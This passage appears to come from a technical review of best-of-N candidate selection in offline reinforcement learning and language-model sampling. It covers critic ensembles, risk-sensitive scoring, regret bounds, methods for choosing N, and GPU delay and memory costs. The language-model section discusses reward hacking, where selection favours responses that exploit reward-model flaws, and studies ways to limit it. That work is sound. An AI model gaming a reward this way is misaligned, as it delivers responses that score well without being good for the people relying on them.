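
### Later work on ensembles

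Researchers have since adopted independent targets, though not always for the same reason. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) uses them in AntMaze on the grounds that shared targets are too pessimistic there, which is nearly the opposite of the optimism described in the theorem. Both could be true, since repeated subtraction can make some estimates far too low while negative entries in B make others too high.

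Zhang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy with independent critics and a lower confidence bound. On four AntMaze tasks, its average score rose from 63.3 with two critics to 74.0 with four and 85.2 with 64. These results support using larger ensembles, but they don't show how much the critics' independence contributed, because there was no version with shared targets.

A support term can still be needed when the critics have independent targets. Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes had to add a training penalty that lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. The penalty helped when the data came only from experts, and in tasks such as hopping and walking, where a small deviation can cause a fall. If the data contain no poor actions, the critics have no examples to learn from about how bad such actions are.

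Theory supports the same caution. A theorem in *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that ensemble disagreement validly measures uncertainty, provided the training data cover every direction in the critics' feature space. The paper suggests meeting this condition by sharing data between tasks or by training on random out-of-distribution actions. Without such additions, the guarantee is least secure for rare actions, which are the ones where a selection rule most depends on it.

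Critics that share parts of a network have even more errors in common. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) ranks treatments with critics whose two output heads share an encoder, the part of the network that processes the patient's state. Each head estimates values for all 25 treatments, but only the treatment on record receives a training target. The values of rarely given treatments are therefore extrapolations from the shared encoder, and the paper treats disagreement between the heads as a heuristic. In the AntMaze tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, ensembles with shared layers were also unreliable and failed at most settings.

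*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows for shared error. Much like GEM, it ranks candidates by the mean of two critics' estimates minus a multiple of the gap between them, but it uses the ranking to build training targets for agents that keep collecting data. It adds two safeguards that could also be useful at run time.

One safeguard is a minimum level of uncertainty that applies even when the critics agree exactly. The method drops candidates only if the leader is far enough ahead of the first one it would drop. With a minimum uncertainty of 0.05, 16 candidates and an allowed failure probability of 10%, that lead has to exceed about 0.34 even with no disagreement. The other safeguard is a third critic, which re-estimates the chosen action's value. It can lower the training target but can't raise it above the average of the first two critics' estimates.

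Even a good measure of disagreement needs a suitable weight λ. Upadhyay (2026) argues in *UNIQ* that the same amount of disagreement can mean high uncertainty in one task and low uncertainty in another. He subtracted disagreement from value estimates during training. Raising its weight from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on walker2d-medium and from 58.1 to 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay.

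His remedy is to hold back part of the dataset, measure the value network's prediction errors on it, and divide the disagreement by a high quantile of those errors. Without this step, the score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because these figures come from single runs and the full method scored 101.6 on the same task in the main results. The results also give limited support for using a separate weight per task. A weight of 0 did better than 1 on both tasks, and across four tasks, separate weights averaged 59.4, only 1.7 points more than using 0 everywhere.

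### Deriving value from action likelihood

GEM estimates value and likelihood with different models and adds the results. *Generative Value Classifier* instead calculates the value from likelihoods. Its critic asks how likely the action would be if the return were known to be high, and how likely if it were low. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a distribution over returns:

p(g | s, a) = p(a | s, g) · p(g | s) / p(a | s)

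Here g is one of a fixed set of possible returns. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) is the mean of this distribution.

Suppose a reach for the mug returns either 0 or 10, and both are equally likely before the action is known. If a particular reach has density 0.20 among attempts that return 10 and 0.05 among those that return 0, its probability of returning 10 is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and its estimated value is 8.

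A reach that is ten times rarer in both groups, with densities of 0.020 and 0.005, also has a value of 8, because the overall density p(a | s) cancels out. So the method doesn't penalize rare actions, even though it works with action likelihoods. For a very unusual action, the estimate depends on the ratio of two small densities, both of which the model has to extrapolate. Drawing candidates from an imitator limits this risk, but a designer who wants explicit control over support still needs a term like GEM's.

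The critic can only approximate these densities. It adds noise to the action and measures how well a flow model, given each possible return, predicts the direction from the noise back to the action. A smaller error counts as a higher likelihood. Because these likelihoods are approximate, training also pushes the resulting Q(s, a) directly toward the usual target.

The closest comparison is with BFN, which uses the same kind of actor and the same best-of-N selection but an ordinary critic. Averaged over seven groups of simulated offline tasks, the success rate was about 49% with the likelihood-based critic and about 44% with BFN. The advantage was 12 percentage points on the scene tasks and 9 on puzzle-4x4, while the two methods were almost level on three of the other groups.

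An experiment on tool hanging, where the robot kept collecting data, helps explain the gain. The full method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about 50% without the loss for modeling actions and about 70% when that loss remained but no longer linked actions to returns. Roughly half the loss's benefit therefore came from learning to model actions at all, probably because this gives the network more to learn from than a single number per step.

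The ranking also depends on whether candidates are scored with the same noise. With one noise level per score, success was about 80% when all candidates shared the same noise and about 60% when each had its own. Shared noise makes the comparison fairer because no candidate can rank higher just by getting easier noise.

### Scoring for bad luck

None of these scores protects against the chance that the fast reach described earlier turns out badly. To do that, a system has to estimate the spread of returns as well as their mean.

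Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2025), in *RAMAC*, train a critic that predicts quantiles of the return, such as the value that only 5% of outcomes fall below. Averaging its quantiles below the 10% level gives an estimate of CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes. The policy, a diffusion or flow model, then trains to minimize:

imitation loss − η · CVaR

The number η sets how far the policy departs from imitation to improve its worst outcomes. Unlike λ and w, it is fixed during training.

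Fukazawa and colleagues tested the diffusion version on six datasets for simulated running, hopping and walking, with rare, heavy penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. This version had the best CVaR on five of the six. On Walker2d-medium-expert, its average return was 1,709 and its CVaR was 573, compared with 1,309 and 468 for the best competitor, a flow policy trained for average return. Each CVaR comes from 50 episodes, so it depends on about the five worst.

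The exception was Hopper-medium-expert, where the method had an average return of 131 and a CVaR of −167. ORAAC, an older method that makes bounded changes to an imitator's actions, had 714 and 375. The new method stayed closer to the data, with 0.77% of its actions out of distribution compared with 2.68% for ORAAC, but this did not protect the robot from bad outcomes on this task.

Fukazawa and colleagues also derive a bound on how much out-of-distribution actions can lower CVaR. If a policy takes such actions with probability δ, the CVaR over the worst tenth can fall by at most 10δ times the range of possible returns. An error rate of 1% could therefore lower CVaR by a tenth of the range, and at 10% the bound equals the whole range and guarantees nothing. Policies judged on rare outcomes need to limit out-of-distribution actions much more tightly than policies judged on the average.

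Designers could use the same critic to choose among candidates. Replacing mean(Q) in GEM's score with CVaR, the average return over the worst share of outcomes, would favor the slow, safe reach over the fast one. Designers could change the size of that share after training. A smaller share would make the current choice more cautious, but the predicted returns would still be based on later actions coming from the policy used in training.

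## Deciding how many candidates to draw

A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include good actions, but also overrated ones, so the return can rise or fall as N grows.

### How large the biggest error can get

Each candidate's score can be written as its true worth plus an error ε. Even if every error averages zero, the largest of several errors averages more than zero, just as the highest of several dice averages more than 3.5. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on that average for GEM, whose N + 1 candidates are N samples and the anchor.

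They assume that each error is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Formally, E[exp(tε)] ≤ exp(σ²t²/2) for every number t. For any positive t, the argument runs as follows:

1. The exponential of the largest error is one term in the sum of all the exponentials, so exp(t · max ε) ≤ Σ exp(tεⱼ).
2. Averaging both sides and applying the assumption to each term gives E[exp(t · max ε)] ≤ (N + 1) · exp(σ²t²/2).
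3. By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · E[max ε]) is no larger than the left side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max ε] ≤ ln(N + 1)/t + σ²t/2.
4. The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln(N + 1))/σ, which gives the bound:

E[max ε] ≤ σ√(2 ln(N + 1))

The table compares this bound with the actual average for independent errors that follow a bell curve.

| N | Upper bound | Average for independent normal errors |
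|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18σ | 0.56σ |
| 64 | 2.89σ | 2.35σ |
| 1,024 | 3.72σ | 3.25σ |

Wang and colleagues also say that the largest error grows at least as fast as √(log N) under broad conditions, but their derivation shows only that it grows no faster. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note in *From Curiosity to Caution*, in their analysis of language models, that this upper bound is nearly exact at large N for independent normal errors.

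Wang and colleagues assume independent errors, but the four steps don't use that assumption. If the candidates share part of their error, the bound still holds and the true maximum is smaller. Assuming a single σ is more doubtful, because a critic's errors are probably larger for actions that are rare in the data. The bound also applies to the largest error in the set, and the selected candidate's error may be smaller.

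### Why a growing error doesn't always lower the return

Suppose the true values of the proposed reaches for the mug have a standard deviation of 2 points, the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. On average, four-fifths of the estimated lead that the critic's top-rated reach has over the average reach is then real, and one-fifth is error. With 16 candidates, the top-rated reach is about 3.2 points better than the average reach, and the critic overrates it by 0.8. With 1,024 candidates, both figures rise, to 5.8 and 1.5.

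Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If ρ is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values, best-of-N achieves 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the gain that a perfect score would give, for any N. With ρ = 1, that is 71%. Drawing more candidates therefore never lowers the average true value of the selected one, although the gap to perfect selection widens.

Drawing more candidates lowers the return only if large scoring errors are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose 30% of the proposed reaches succeed, 69% miss harmlessly, and 1% hit the bottle but have the highest scores. The robot succeeds if its N candidates include at least one good reach and none of the overrated ones, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.69^N.

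| N | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

Up to N = 8, drawing more candidates helps mainly because it makes finding a good reach more likely. After that, almost every set already contains one, and further draws mostly raise the chance of including an overrated reach. A λ or w penalty that ranked the overrated reaches below the good ones would remove the resulting decline.

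### Two measured curves

Wang and colleagues varied N, the number of candidates drawn, on trained GEM networks and averaged the normalized scores. Lin and colleagues varied N on Cube-Double, a task in which a simulated robot arm moves two cubes. They measured success with two critics and used no support term.

| N | GEM, mean score | Cube-Double, IQL critic | Cube-Double, TRL critic |
|---|---|---|---|
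| 1 | 65.77 | 5.33% | 5.33% |
| 2 | – | 69.33% | 19.47% |
| 4 | – | 77.07% | 26.13% |
| 8 | – | 69.33% | 18.67% |
| 16 | – | 68.80% | 11.73% |
| 32 | – | 62.40% | 11.20% |
| 64 | 72.32 | – | – |
| 1,024 | 72.79 | – | – |
| 2,048 | 73.41 | – | – |

GEM's score rises by 7.64 points between N = 1 and N = 2,048, and 6.55 of those points come by N = 64. With the anchor and no samples, the score is 64.24. Each average covers 846 runs with a standard deviation of 31 to 35 points, mostly because the tasks differ so much. If the runs were independent, the difference between N = 64 and N = 2,048 would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the 1.09-point gain. Comparing the same networks at both settings could be more precise, but the published averages don't allow it. Wang and colleagues chose 1,024 as their default, and they report consistent gains only for the running, hopping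 and Maze2D tasks, leaving out AntMaze.

On Cube-Double, success with the IQL critic peaks at N = 4 and is almost 15 points lower at N = 32. The reported uncertainties are below 3 points, so this decline is much clearer than the one on Puzzle-4x4. Drawing more candidates can't explain the decline by itself, because picking at random from 32 candidates gave 6.67% success, about the same as the imitator's 7.20% with one draw.

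The jump from 5% to 69% with one extra candidate is plausible because small improvements compound over a long task. Suppose a task needs 50 good decisions in a row and each proposal is good 94% of the time. With one draw per decision, the robot succeeds about 5% of the time. With two draws and perfect ranking, a decision fails only if both proposals are bad, which happens 0.36% of the time, and success rises to about 84%. Small increases in the rate of bad choices compound in the same way, so a large N can also greatly reduce success.

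Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to out-of-distribution proposals, which the critic often overrates and which become more numerous as N grows. This explanation is reasonable, but the success rates alone are not enough to test it. Data on how typical the selected actions were at each N would help.

It is tempting to conclude that GEM's support term prevents the decline seen on Cube-Double. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that:

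- GEM's curve averages many tasks, so gains on some could hide losses on others.
- GEM's proposer is a mixture trained with the critic's help, while Lin and colleagues use a flow-based imitator.
- GEM's score includes λ as well as the support term.
- The two experiments share only one value of N. GEM's score could peak at N = 8 and fall by N = 64 without this showing in the data.

GEM's ablations give more direct evidence. Removing the support term at N = 1,024 lowered the average score by 11.57 points. It also raised the share of decisions in which the selected action was more than two standard deviations less typical than the average candidate, from 0.7% to 21.7%. The effect on scores varied widely across tasks. All three Maze2D tasks lost nearly their whole score, while antmaze-medium-diverse rose from 6 to 74. The standard deviation across tasks was 37.56, which gives the average loss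 a standard error of about 9 points. The ablation also covers only one value of N, so Wang and colleagues would need a second curve, without the support term, to show that support matters more as N grows.

The best N can vary even between goals in the same environment. In Lin and colleagues' tests with the IQL critic, the best N on AntMaze-Large was 16 for one goal, 2 for another and 1 for the other three. It was 8 or less in 23 of all 30 tasks and 32 in only two.

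### A critic trained for a different policy

Changing N also changes the policy, but the critic's estimates stay the same, and they are based on a particular policy choosing the later actions. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues train their critic on the assumption that every later action will be a single sample from the policy. At run time, their program can instead take the best of N samples at every step, which makes the later actions different from those assumed in training.

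If the critic is exact for the single-sample policy, choosing the best of N at every step can't do worse on average than taking a single sample. But a larger N can do worse than a smaller one. Suppose the robot grips the mug and then puts it down, and the proposer suggests a firm grip and a loose grip equally often. After a firm grip, every placement returns 6. After a loose grip, half the proposed placements return 10 and half return 0. Under single sampling, the critic correctly values the firm grip at 6 and the loose grip at 5.

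| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5.50 | 6.38 | 6.21 | 6.02 |

With eight candidates, the robot would almost always find a placement worth 10 after a loose grip. But it almost never uses that grip, because the critic values it at 5, as if the robot would draw only one candidate at the next step. With two candidates, both are loose grips a quarter of the time, so the robot sometimes takes the better path by accident. Performance can therefore peak and then fall as the number of candidates grows, even if the critic is accurate for the policy it was trained on. A decline alone doesn't prove that the critic overrates rare actions.

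Hansen-Estruch and colleagues worked out which policy an IQL critic evaluates. IQL estimates the value V(s) of a state with a lopsided squared error, whose weight is τ for recorded actions with values above V(s) and 1 − τ for those below. They prove that V(s) is then the average value under a reweighted version of the recorded behavior:

π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · weight(a), where the weight is τ if Q(s, a) > V(s) and 1 − τ otherwise

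With τ = 0.9, the better actions get nine times the weight of the others. A program can approximate this policy by drawing N candidates from an imitator and choosing one at random according to these weights. The approximation improves as N grows. If the program always picks the highest-valued candidate instead, its policy keeps changing as N grows and doesn't match the weighted one. The earlier finding that picking the highest-valued candidate tends to work better suggests that the benefit of stronger selection can outweigh this mismatch. Both GEM and the IQL version of Lin and colleagues' method have the mismatch, which may affect their curves.

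Designers could remove the mismatch by using best-of-N in the critic's training targets, as BCQ and EMaQ do. The critic would then suit one value of N, so changing N after training would bring the mismatch back.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues found that, on five tasks with a simulated robot arm, policies trained with less computation matched the best-trained version when they used more refinement steps and the best of N = 8 samples. Because the comparison changed both settings together, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from N. They also note that theory doesn't guarantee a gain, because training may already have moved the policy to the actions its critic rates highest.

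### How coverage limits best-of-N in language models

Developers also use best-of-N with language models. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a *reward model* trained to predict quality gives each one a score, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. If the whole response counts as one action, no later decision depends on N, so the critic mismatch disappears and any decline at large N must come from errors in the score. Researchers call this decline *reward hacking*, because selection increasingly favors responses that exploit flaws in the reward model.

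Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how much reward best-of-N can lose this way. Their result for a given prompt depends on two quantities:

- **Reward-model error (ε):** the root-mean-square difference between estimated and true reward over the language model's own responses.
- **Coverage (C):** the average, over responses from a better comparison policy, of the comparison policy's probability divided by the language model's probability. A lower C means better coverage.

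Suppose 5% of the model's responses are correct, and the comparison policy gives only those responses, in the same proportions as the model does. Each correct response is then 20 times as likely under the comparison policy as under the model, so C = 20.

They measure *regret*, the comparison policy's average true reward minus that of the selection method. If true rewards lie between 0 and R and N is large enough relative to C, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times:

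R · C · ln(R/ε)/N + ε√N

The first part reflects the risk of missing good responses, and the second reflects reward hacking. Quadrupling N divides the first part by four and doubles the second.

The √N arises because best-of-N can return a response only if the model draws it, and the chance of drawing it in N tries is at most N times the chance in one. The mean squared error among selected responses is therefore at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N.

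At N = 1,024, √N is 32, while the sub-Gaussian bound is only 3.72σ. They differ because the analyses make different assumptions about rare errors. Huang and colleagues limit only the average squared error, so responses with a total probability of 1/N could each have an error of ε√N. A set of N draws would include at least one of these responses about 63% of the time, much like the overrated reaches in the mug example.

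Huang and colleagues also prove that this weakness is real by constructing cases in which the regret is at least about ε√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For every N, they also find a case with good coverage in which the regret is at least about ε^(2/3). A better method can keep the regret proportional to ε when C is fixed. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

Best-of-N does better when the probability ratio is bounded for every response, not just on average. In the example with 5% correct answers, every ratio is 20, so the chance of drawing no correct answer falls roughly as exp(−N/20). A moderate N is therefore enough, and the reward-hacking part stays small. When the ratio is bounded in this way, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible regret.

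### Separating caution from the candidate budget

In plain best-of-N, a small N is the only protection against reward hacking, but it also limits the search for good responses. *InferenceTimePessimism*, the algorithm Huang and colleagues propose, uses a separate number β to set the caution. A larger β keeps the choice closer to the language model's usual responses. The algorithm works as follows:

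1. Draw N responses and score them with the reward model.
2. Find a cutoff c for which the average of max(0, (score − c)/β) over these responses equals 1.
3. Give every response the weight max(0, (score − c)/β). Responses below the cutoff get no weight.
4. Draw a fresh set of N responses and go through them in order. Accept each one with probability equal to its weight divided by (R − c)/β, which is the largest possible weight.
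5. Return the first accepted response. If the program accepts none, return one further draw.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so a response scoring 0.8 is three times as likely to be accepted as one scoring 0.6. With β = 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.6 and only the best response gets any weight. With β = 0.4, the cutoff falls to 0.1 and all four get some weight.

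The guarantee comes from the policy that these weights approximate when N is large. That policy maximizes:

average estimated reward − β · (C(π) − 1)/2

Here C(π) measures how far a policy π moves from the language model's own distribution, using the same ratio as before. The argument has four steps:

1. For any policy π, the average error of the reward model is at most ε√C(π), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
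2. The chosen policy maximizes the objective, so it does at least as well on it as the comparison policy, whose coverage is C.
3. Replacing estimated rewards with true ones adds at most ε√C for the comparison policy and ε√C(π) for the chosen one. The regret is therefore at most ε√C + βC/2 + ε√C(π) − βC(π)/2.
4. The last two terms together can't exceed ε²/(2β), however far the chosen policy moves. This gives:

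regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

A large β keeps the policy too close to the language model, which makes the middle term large, while a small β makes the policy rely too heavily on the reward model, which makes the last term large. Setting β = ε/√C balances the two terms and gives a regret of at most 2ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4, so this bound is within a factor of eight of the best possible.

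The algorithm has to approximate this policy with a finite number of samples. It needs N to be at least about R/β, times a logarithmic factor, so a smaller β, which makes the policy less cautious, requires more samples. The guarantee then holds, with a larger constant, for every higher N. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but the theorem only guarantees a minimum level of performance. They acknowledge in a footnote that performance can fall as N grows if it starts above that level. The best β depends on C and ε, which designers usually don't know, so they have to tune β.

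In experiments, the method helped most when the reward model was weak. Huang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using the language model Phi-3-Mini, three question sets and four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N with the small OASST reward model lowered accuracy by 5.61% relative to single responses, while the new method raised it by 0.87%. With the larger ARMO-RM, best-of-N did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.12% compared with 12.44% for the new method.

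The new method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, but only the GSM8K result with OASST showed a clear difference, with intervals that don't overlap. The comparison also favored the new method, because it used the best β for each case while best-of-N kept one very large N. Huang and colleagues suggest that the differences are small because every answer is either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N does well on such tasks.

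For robot actions, β would serve a similar purpose to λ and w. But the guarantee would cover only one decision, because changing β or N would also change the later actions that the critic's estimate depends on.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues argue that limiting how far the whole distribution can move is too restrictive, because it also suppresses good responses that are somewhat unusual. Their method, *caution*, instead lowers the scores of individual responses that appear unlike the reward model's training data. It reverses a technique from exploration research that rewards agents for reaching states a network predicts poorly.

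To set it up, they take the features that one layer of the reward model computes for each response. They train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce those features on typical responses, which they sample from the language model itself. The predictor should do well on familiar responses and badly on unfamiliar ones. At run time, the program scores each response as:

estimated reward − λ · (distance between predicted and actual features)²

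Yu and colleagues use a separate set of responses to put both terms on a common scale, so, unlike in GEM, a response's score does not depend on the other candidates. The method also needs only one reward model, whereas the λ penalty in GEM needs several critics.

The test of caution used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model on GSM8K, with N, the number of candidates, raised from 1 to 512. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512.

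| Score used for selection | Peak | N = 512 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 7.7 points |
| Feature penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 1.0 point |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 1.5 points |

Yu and colleagues say that accuracy with caution rises steadily with N, but their table shows a small decline after the peak. The method reduces reward hacking on this task but doesn't eliminate it.

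Most of the benefit at N = 512 comes from the penalty. Ranking by familiarity alone reaches 80.3%, and the reward model adds only 0.8 points. One reason may be that typical responses follow the required answer format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong response that lacked the required final line at or near the top of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

The best balance between the reward model and the penalty changes on other tasks. Yu and colleagues reused the predictor trained on GSM8K for harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the reward model alone fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% at N = 512. The combined score ended at 11.0% and the penalty alone at 22.1%, which suggests that even a reduced weight on such an unreliable reward model can lower accuracy. The penalty alone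 also did best on MATH-500.

The choice of features matters too. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the predictor learned the reward model's features, but at most 74.9% when it learned the outputs of a random network. Larger predictors roughly halved the error in reproducing features, but final accuracy was slightly lower than with most of the small ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer identifies them.

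They also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where rewards are linear and responses follow a bell curve. With a suitable penalty, the gap to perfect selection stays below a fixed limit as N grows, while under best-of-N it keeps growing. As described earlier, the true reward under best-of-N rises with N in this setting, so the theorem shows that a penalty can make better use of many candidates but doesn't explain the fall in accuracy on GSM8K.

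### Choosing N from a measured curve

Since the best N depends on the proposer, the score and the task, designers need to measure the curve for their own system. A practical way to do this is:

1. **Fix the other settings.** Keep λ, w and T constant, because changing any of them can move the peak.
2. **Test doubling values of N.** Start with 1, 2, 4 and 8, and continue until the curve levels off, falls or reaches the limit on delay or memory. Widely spaced values can miss a peak.
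3. **Measure real returns.** The critic's estimate for the winner normally rises with N even when performance gets worse. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K tests, the estimated reward under best-of-N kept rising while accuracy fell.
4. **Use the same networks and starting states for every N.** The differences then depend less on which training run or starting state happened to be easy.
5. **Look at each task separately.** An average can level off while some tasks improve and others get worse.
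6. **Choose the smallest N that is close to the best.** A reasonable rule is to accept any N whose average return is within one standard error of the peak.
7. **Test the chosen N on new episodes.** The highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high, for the same reason that the highest of several critic scores does.

The number of test episodes limits how finely designers can choose N. If success is around 75%, detecting a 5-point difference at two standard errors takes about 600 independent episodes for each value of N. Testing each value from the same starting states can reduce that number.

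On Cube-Double with the IQL critic, the rule gives N = 4, because the results for N = 2 and N = 8 are nearly 8 points lower. For GEM, the published averages support drawing 64 candidates rather than 2,048, because the extra gain from 2,048 is smaller than its estimated standard error. Values between 1 and 64 would still need testing, because a much smaller set might do as well.

If the curve falls sharply after its peak, designers can raise λ or w and measure the curve again. If the decline disappears, that suggests overrated actions caused it. If it remains, the critic may be making errors that neither penalty detects, or it may be evaluating a policy too different from the one in use.

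## What candidates cost in memory and delay

A robot that sends 50 motor commands a second has 20 ms for each decision, including the time it takes to read the sensors. Candidates can run in parallel, so a larger candidate budget N mainly adds computation and memory use, while extra refinement steps T add delay.

### A cost model

Suppose the proposer needs T passes to produce a candidate, and M critics and a behavior model then score it. The work per decision is about:

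work = N × (T × proposer pass + M × critic pass + support evaluation)

Most neural networks run on a GPU, a processor with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. A program can stack the N candidates into a single batch and send the batch through the network together, so the delay follows a different formula:

delay = T × d(N) + scoring time

Here d(N) is the time for one proposer pass over N candidates. Scoring adds roughly one more pass, because the critics don't depend on each other and can run side by side. A simple approximation for d(N) is:

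d(N) = max(fixed time, N × work per candidate / speed of the GPU)

While the GPU has spare capacity, fixed time accounts for most of the delay, and extra candidates add almost nothing to it. Once the batch fills the GPU, the delay grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N.

Memory has to hold the networks' weights plus the intermediate values for N candidates. T hardly affects memory use because each pass can overwrite the previous pass's values.

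GEM's mixture policy needs less computation than the formula gives, because the proposer and the behavior model each run only once per state, regardless of N. Only the critic networks run on every candidate. Wang and colleagues count M(N + 1) critic evaluations and K(N + 1) simple density calculations, where K is the number of Gaussians and the extra candidate is the anchor.

### Why small networks leave a GPU idle

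Lin and colleagues measured how much memory and time it takes to rank an imitator's proposals on Cube-Double. Their program runs ten flow passes on the whole batch and then one pass of two critics. The table gives their results with the IQL critic.

| N | Median delay (ms) | Operations (billions) | GPU memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.011 | 356 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.026 | 550 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.052 | 550 |
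| 8 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 550 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.209 | 550 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.434 | 552 |

The proposer and the critics are small networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, and one pass through any of them takes about 1.1 million operations per candidate. Each candidate needs ten proposer passes and one pass through each of two critics, so the cost model predicts about 0.42 billion operations for 32 candidates, close to the reported 0.434 billion.

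The delay rises by 0.17 ms between N = 1 and N = 2, because with one candidate the program has nothing to rank and skips the critics. From N = 2 to N = 32, the work grows about 17-fold while the delay stays at 0.5 ms or slightly less. The small drop at N = 32 may be noise, or the GPU software may have switched to a routine better suited to large batches.

The GPU performs about 33 billion operations per second with one candidate and about a trillion with 32. Current GPUs can perform tens of trillions, so even the larger batch leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Nearly all the delay comes from steps that take about as long for one candidate as for 32, such as starting each layer's calculation and fetching its weights from memory.

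The memory figures are a poor guide to how much memory each candidate needs. Memory use rose by 194 MiB between N = 1 and N = 2, more than one extra action can account for. It also reached 542 MiB when the program drew 32 candidates and picked one at random, so the critics explain little of the increase. Each network has only about half a million weights, which take up roughly 2 MB. The GPU software probably reserves a large block of memory as soon as it has to process a batch.

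These delays are medians. A control loop must also meet its deadline in slow cycles, so designers need to know the delay that, say, 99% of decisions stay under.

### GEM's measurements against IDQL's

Wang and colleagues varied N for GEM and both N and T for IDQL, the method that ranks samples from a diffusion model.

| Method | Setting varied | Delay (ms) | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | N = 1 | 1.25 | 20.76 |
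| GEM | N = 64 | 1.26 | 21.91 |
| GEM | N = 1,024 | 1.27 | 42.35 |
| GEM | N = 2,048 | 1.33 | 80.83 |
| IDQL | T = 10 | 2.04 | 20.71 |
| IDQL | T = 20 | 4.11 | 20.71 |
| IDQL | T = 50 | 10.10 | 20.71 |
| IDQL | T = 100 | 20.37 | 20.71 |
| IDQL | N = 1 | 10.17 | 20.71 |
| IDQL | N = 2,048 | 10.12 | 20.71 |

GEM's delay rose by only 6% between N = 1 and N = 2,048, while its memory use almost quadrupled. Each extra candidate added about 21 KB between N = 64 and N = 1,024, and about 38 KB between N = 1,024 and N = 2,048. Even the largest total is small for a GPU with several gigabytes of memory. The same growth could become a problem with bigger networks, and Wang and colleagues warn that memory may limit N when actions have many dimensions.

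IDQL's delay grew by about 0.2 ms per refinement step. Its memory stayed the same as T increased, as the cost model predicts.

IDQL's memory use did not change with N, which is much harder to explain. In Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' design, every pass at N = 2,048 handles 2,048 unfinished actions, so memory should have grown, as it did for GEM. The benchmark probably generated one action per decision and ignored the setting for N.

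The delays support this explanation. A straight line through IDQL's delays for different T reaches almost exactly zero at T = 0, which leaves no time for the critic to rank candidates. Another reason to doubt the memory figures is that IDQL and the Decision Transformer, which generates actions with a sequence model, are both listed at 20.71 MB, although the Decision Transformer has more than twice as many parameters.

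A second set of measurements in the same paper adds to the doubt. In these, GEM uses 50.8 MB of memory at every N, and its delay falls slightly, from 1.31 to 1.25 ms, as N rises from 1 to 2,048. The program may have used the same N each time, or its peak-memory counter may have kept the highest value from an earlier run. If the program used the same N each time, these delays can't be used to judge the effect of N.

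The second set also includes IFQL, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe as a flow-model version of IDQL. Its delay should therefore grow with T and its memory with N. But the delay stayed at about 1.8 ms for every T from 10 to 100, and the memory stayed at 20.8 MB for every N, so some of the settings were apparently never passed to the programs under test.

The measurements show that diffusion steps add delay in proportion to their number, and the first set suggests that GEM can score 2,048 candidates with little extra delay. They don't show how much delay IDQL adds by generating many candidates, so they don't establish that extra candidates generally add less delay than extra diffusion steps. The cost model suggests that, with networks this small, extra candidates would add little delay for IDQL too.

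The range of T also makes diffusion look slow, since five steps at 0.2 ms each would take about 1 ms, less than GEM's delay. Lin and colleagues' program ran ten flow passes and ranked 32 candidates in 0.44 ms, about a third of GEM's time with a single proposer pass. Differences in hardware and software can thus outweigh differences between methods, and Wang and colleagues don't name the GPU they used.

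Designers can avoid most of these problems when they time their own system:

- **Time the whole decision.** Include scoring and the transfer of the chosen action back from the GPU.
- **Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock.** Programs usually hand work to the GPU and carry on, so a careless timer measures only how long it takes to issue the instructions.
- **Count the candidates.** Check that the program scores N of them at each decision, and that memory rises when N is large.

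### Why throughput can fall while delay stays flat

Delay is the time one robot waits for an action. Throughput is the number of decisions a computer completes per second, possibly for many robots at once. GEM's throughput fell sharply as N increased, even though its measured delay barely changed.

| N | Decisions per second | Time per decision (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,254 | 0.19 |
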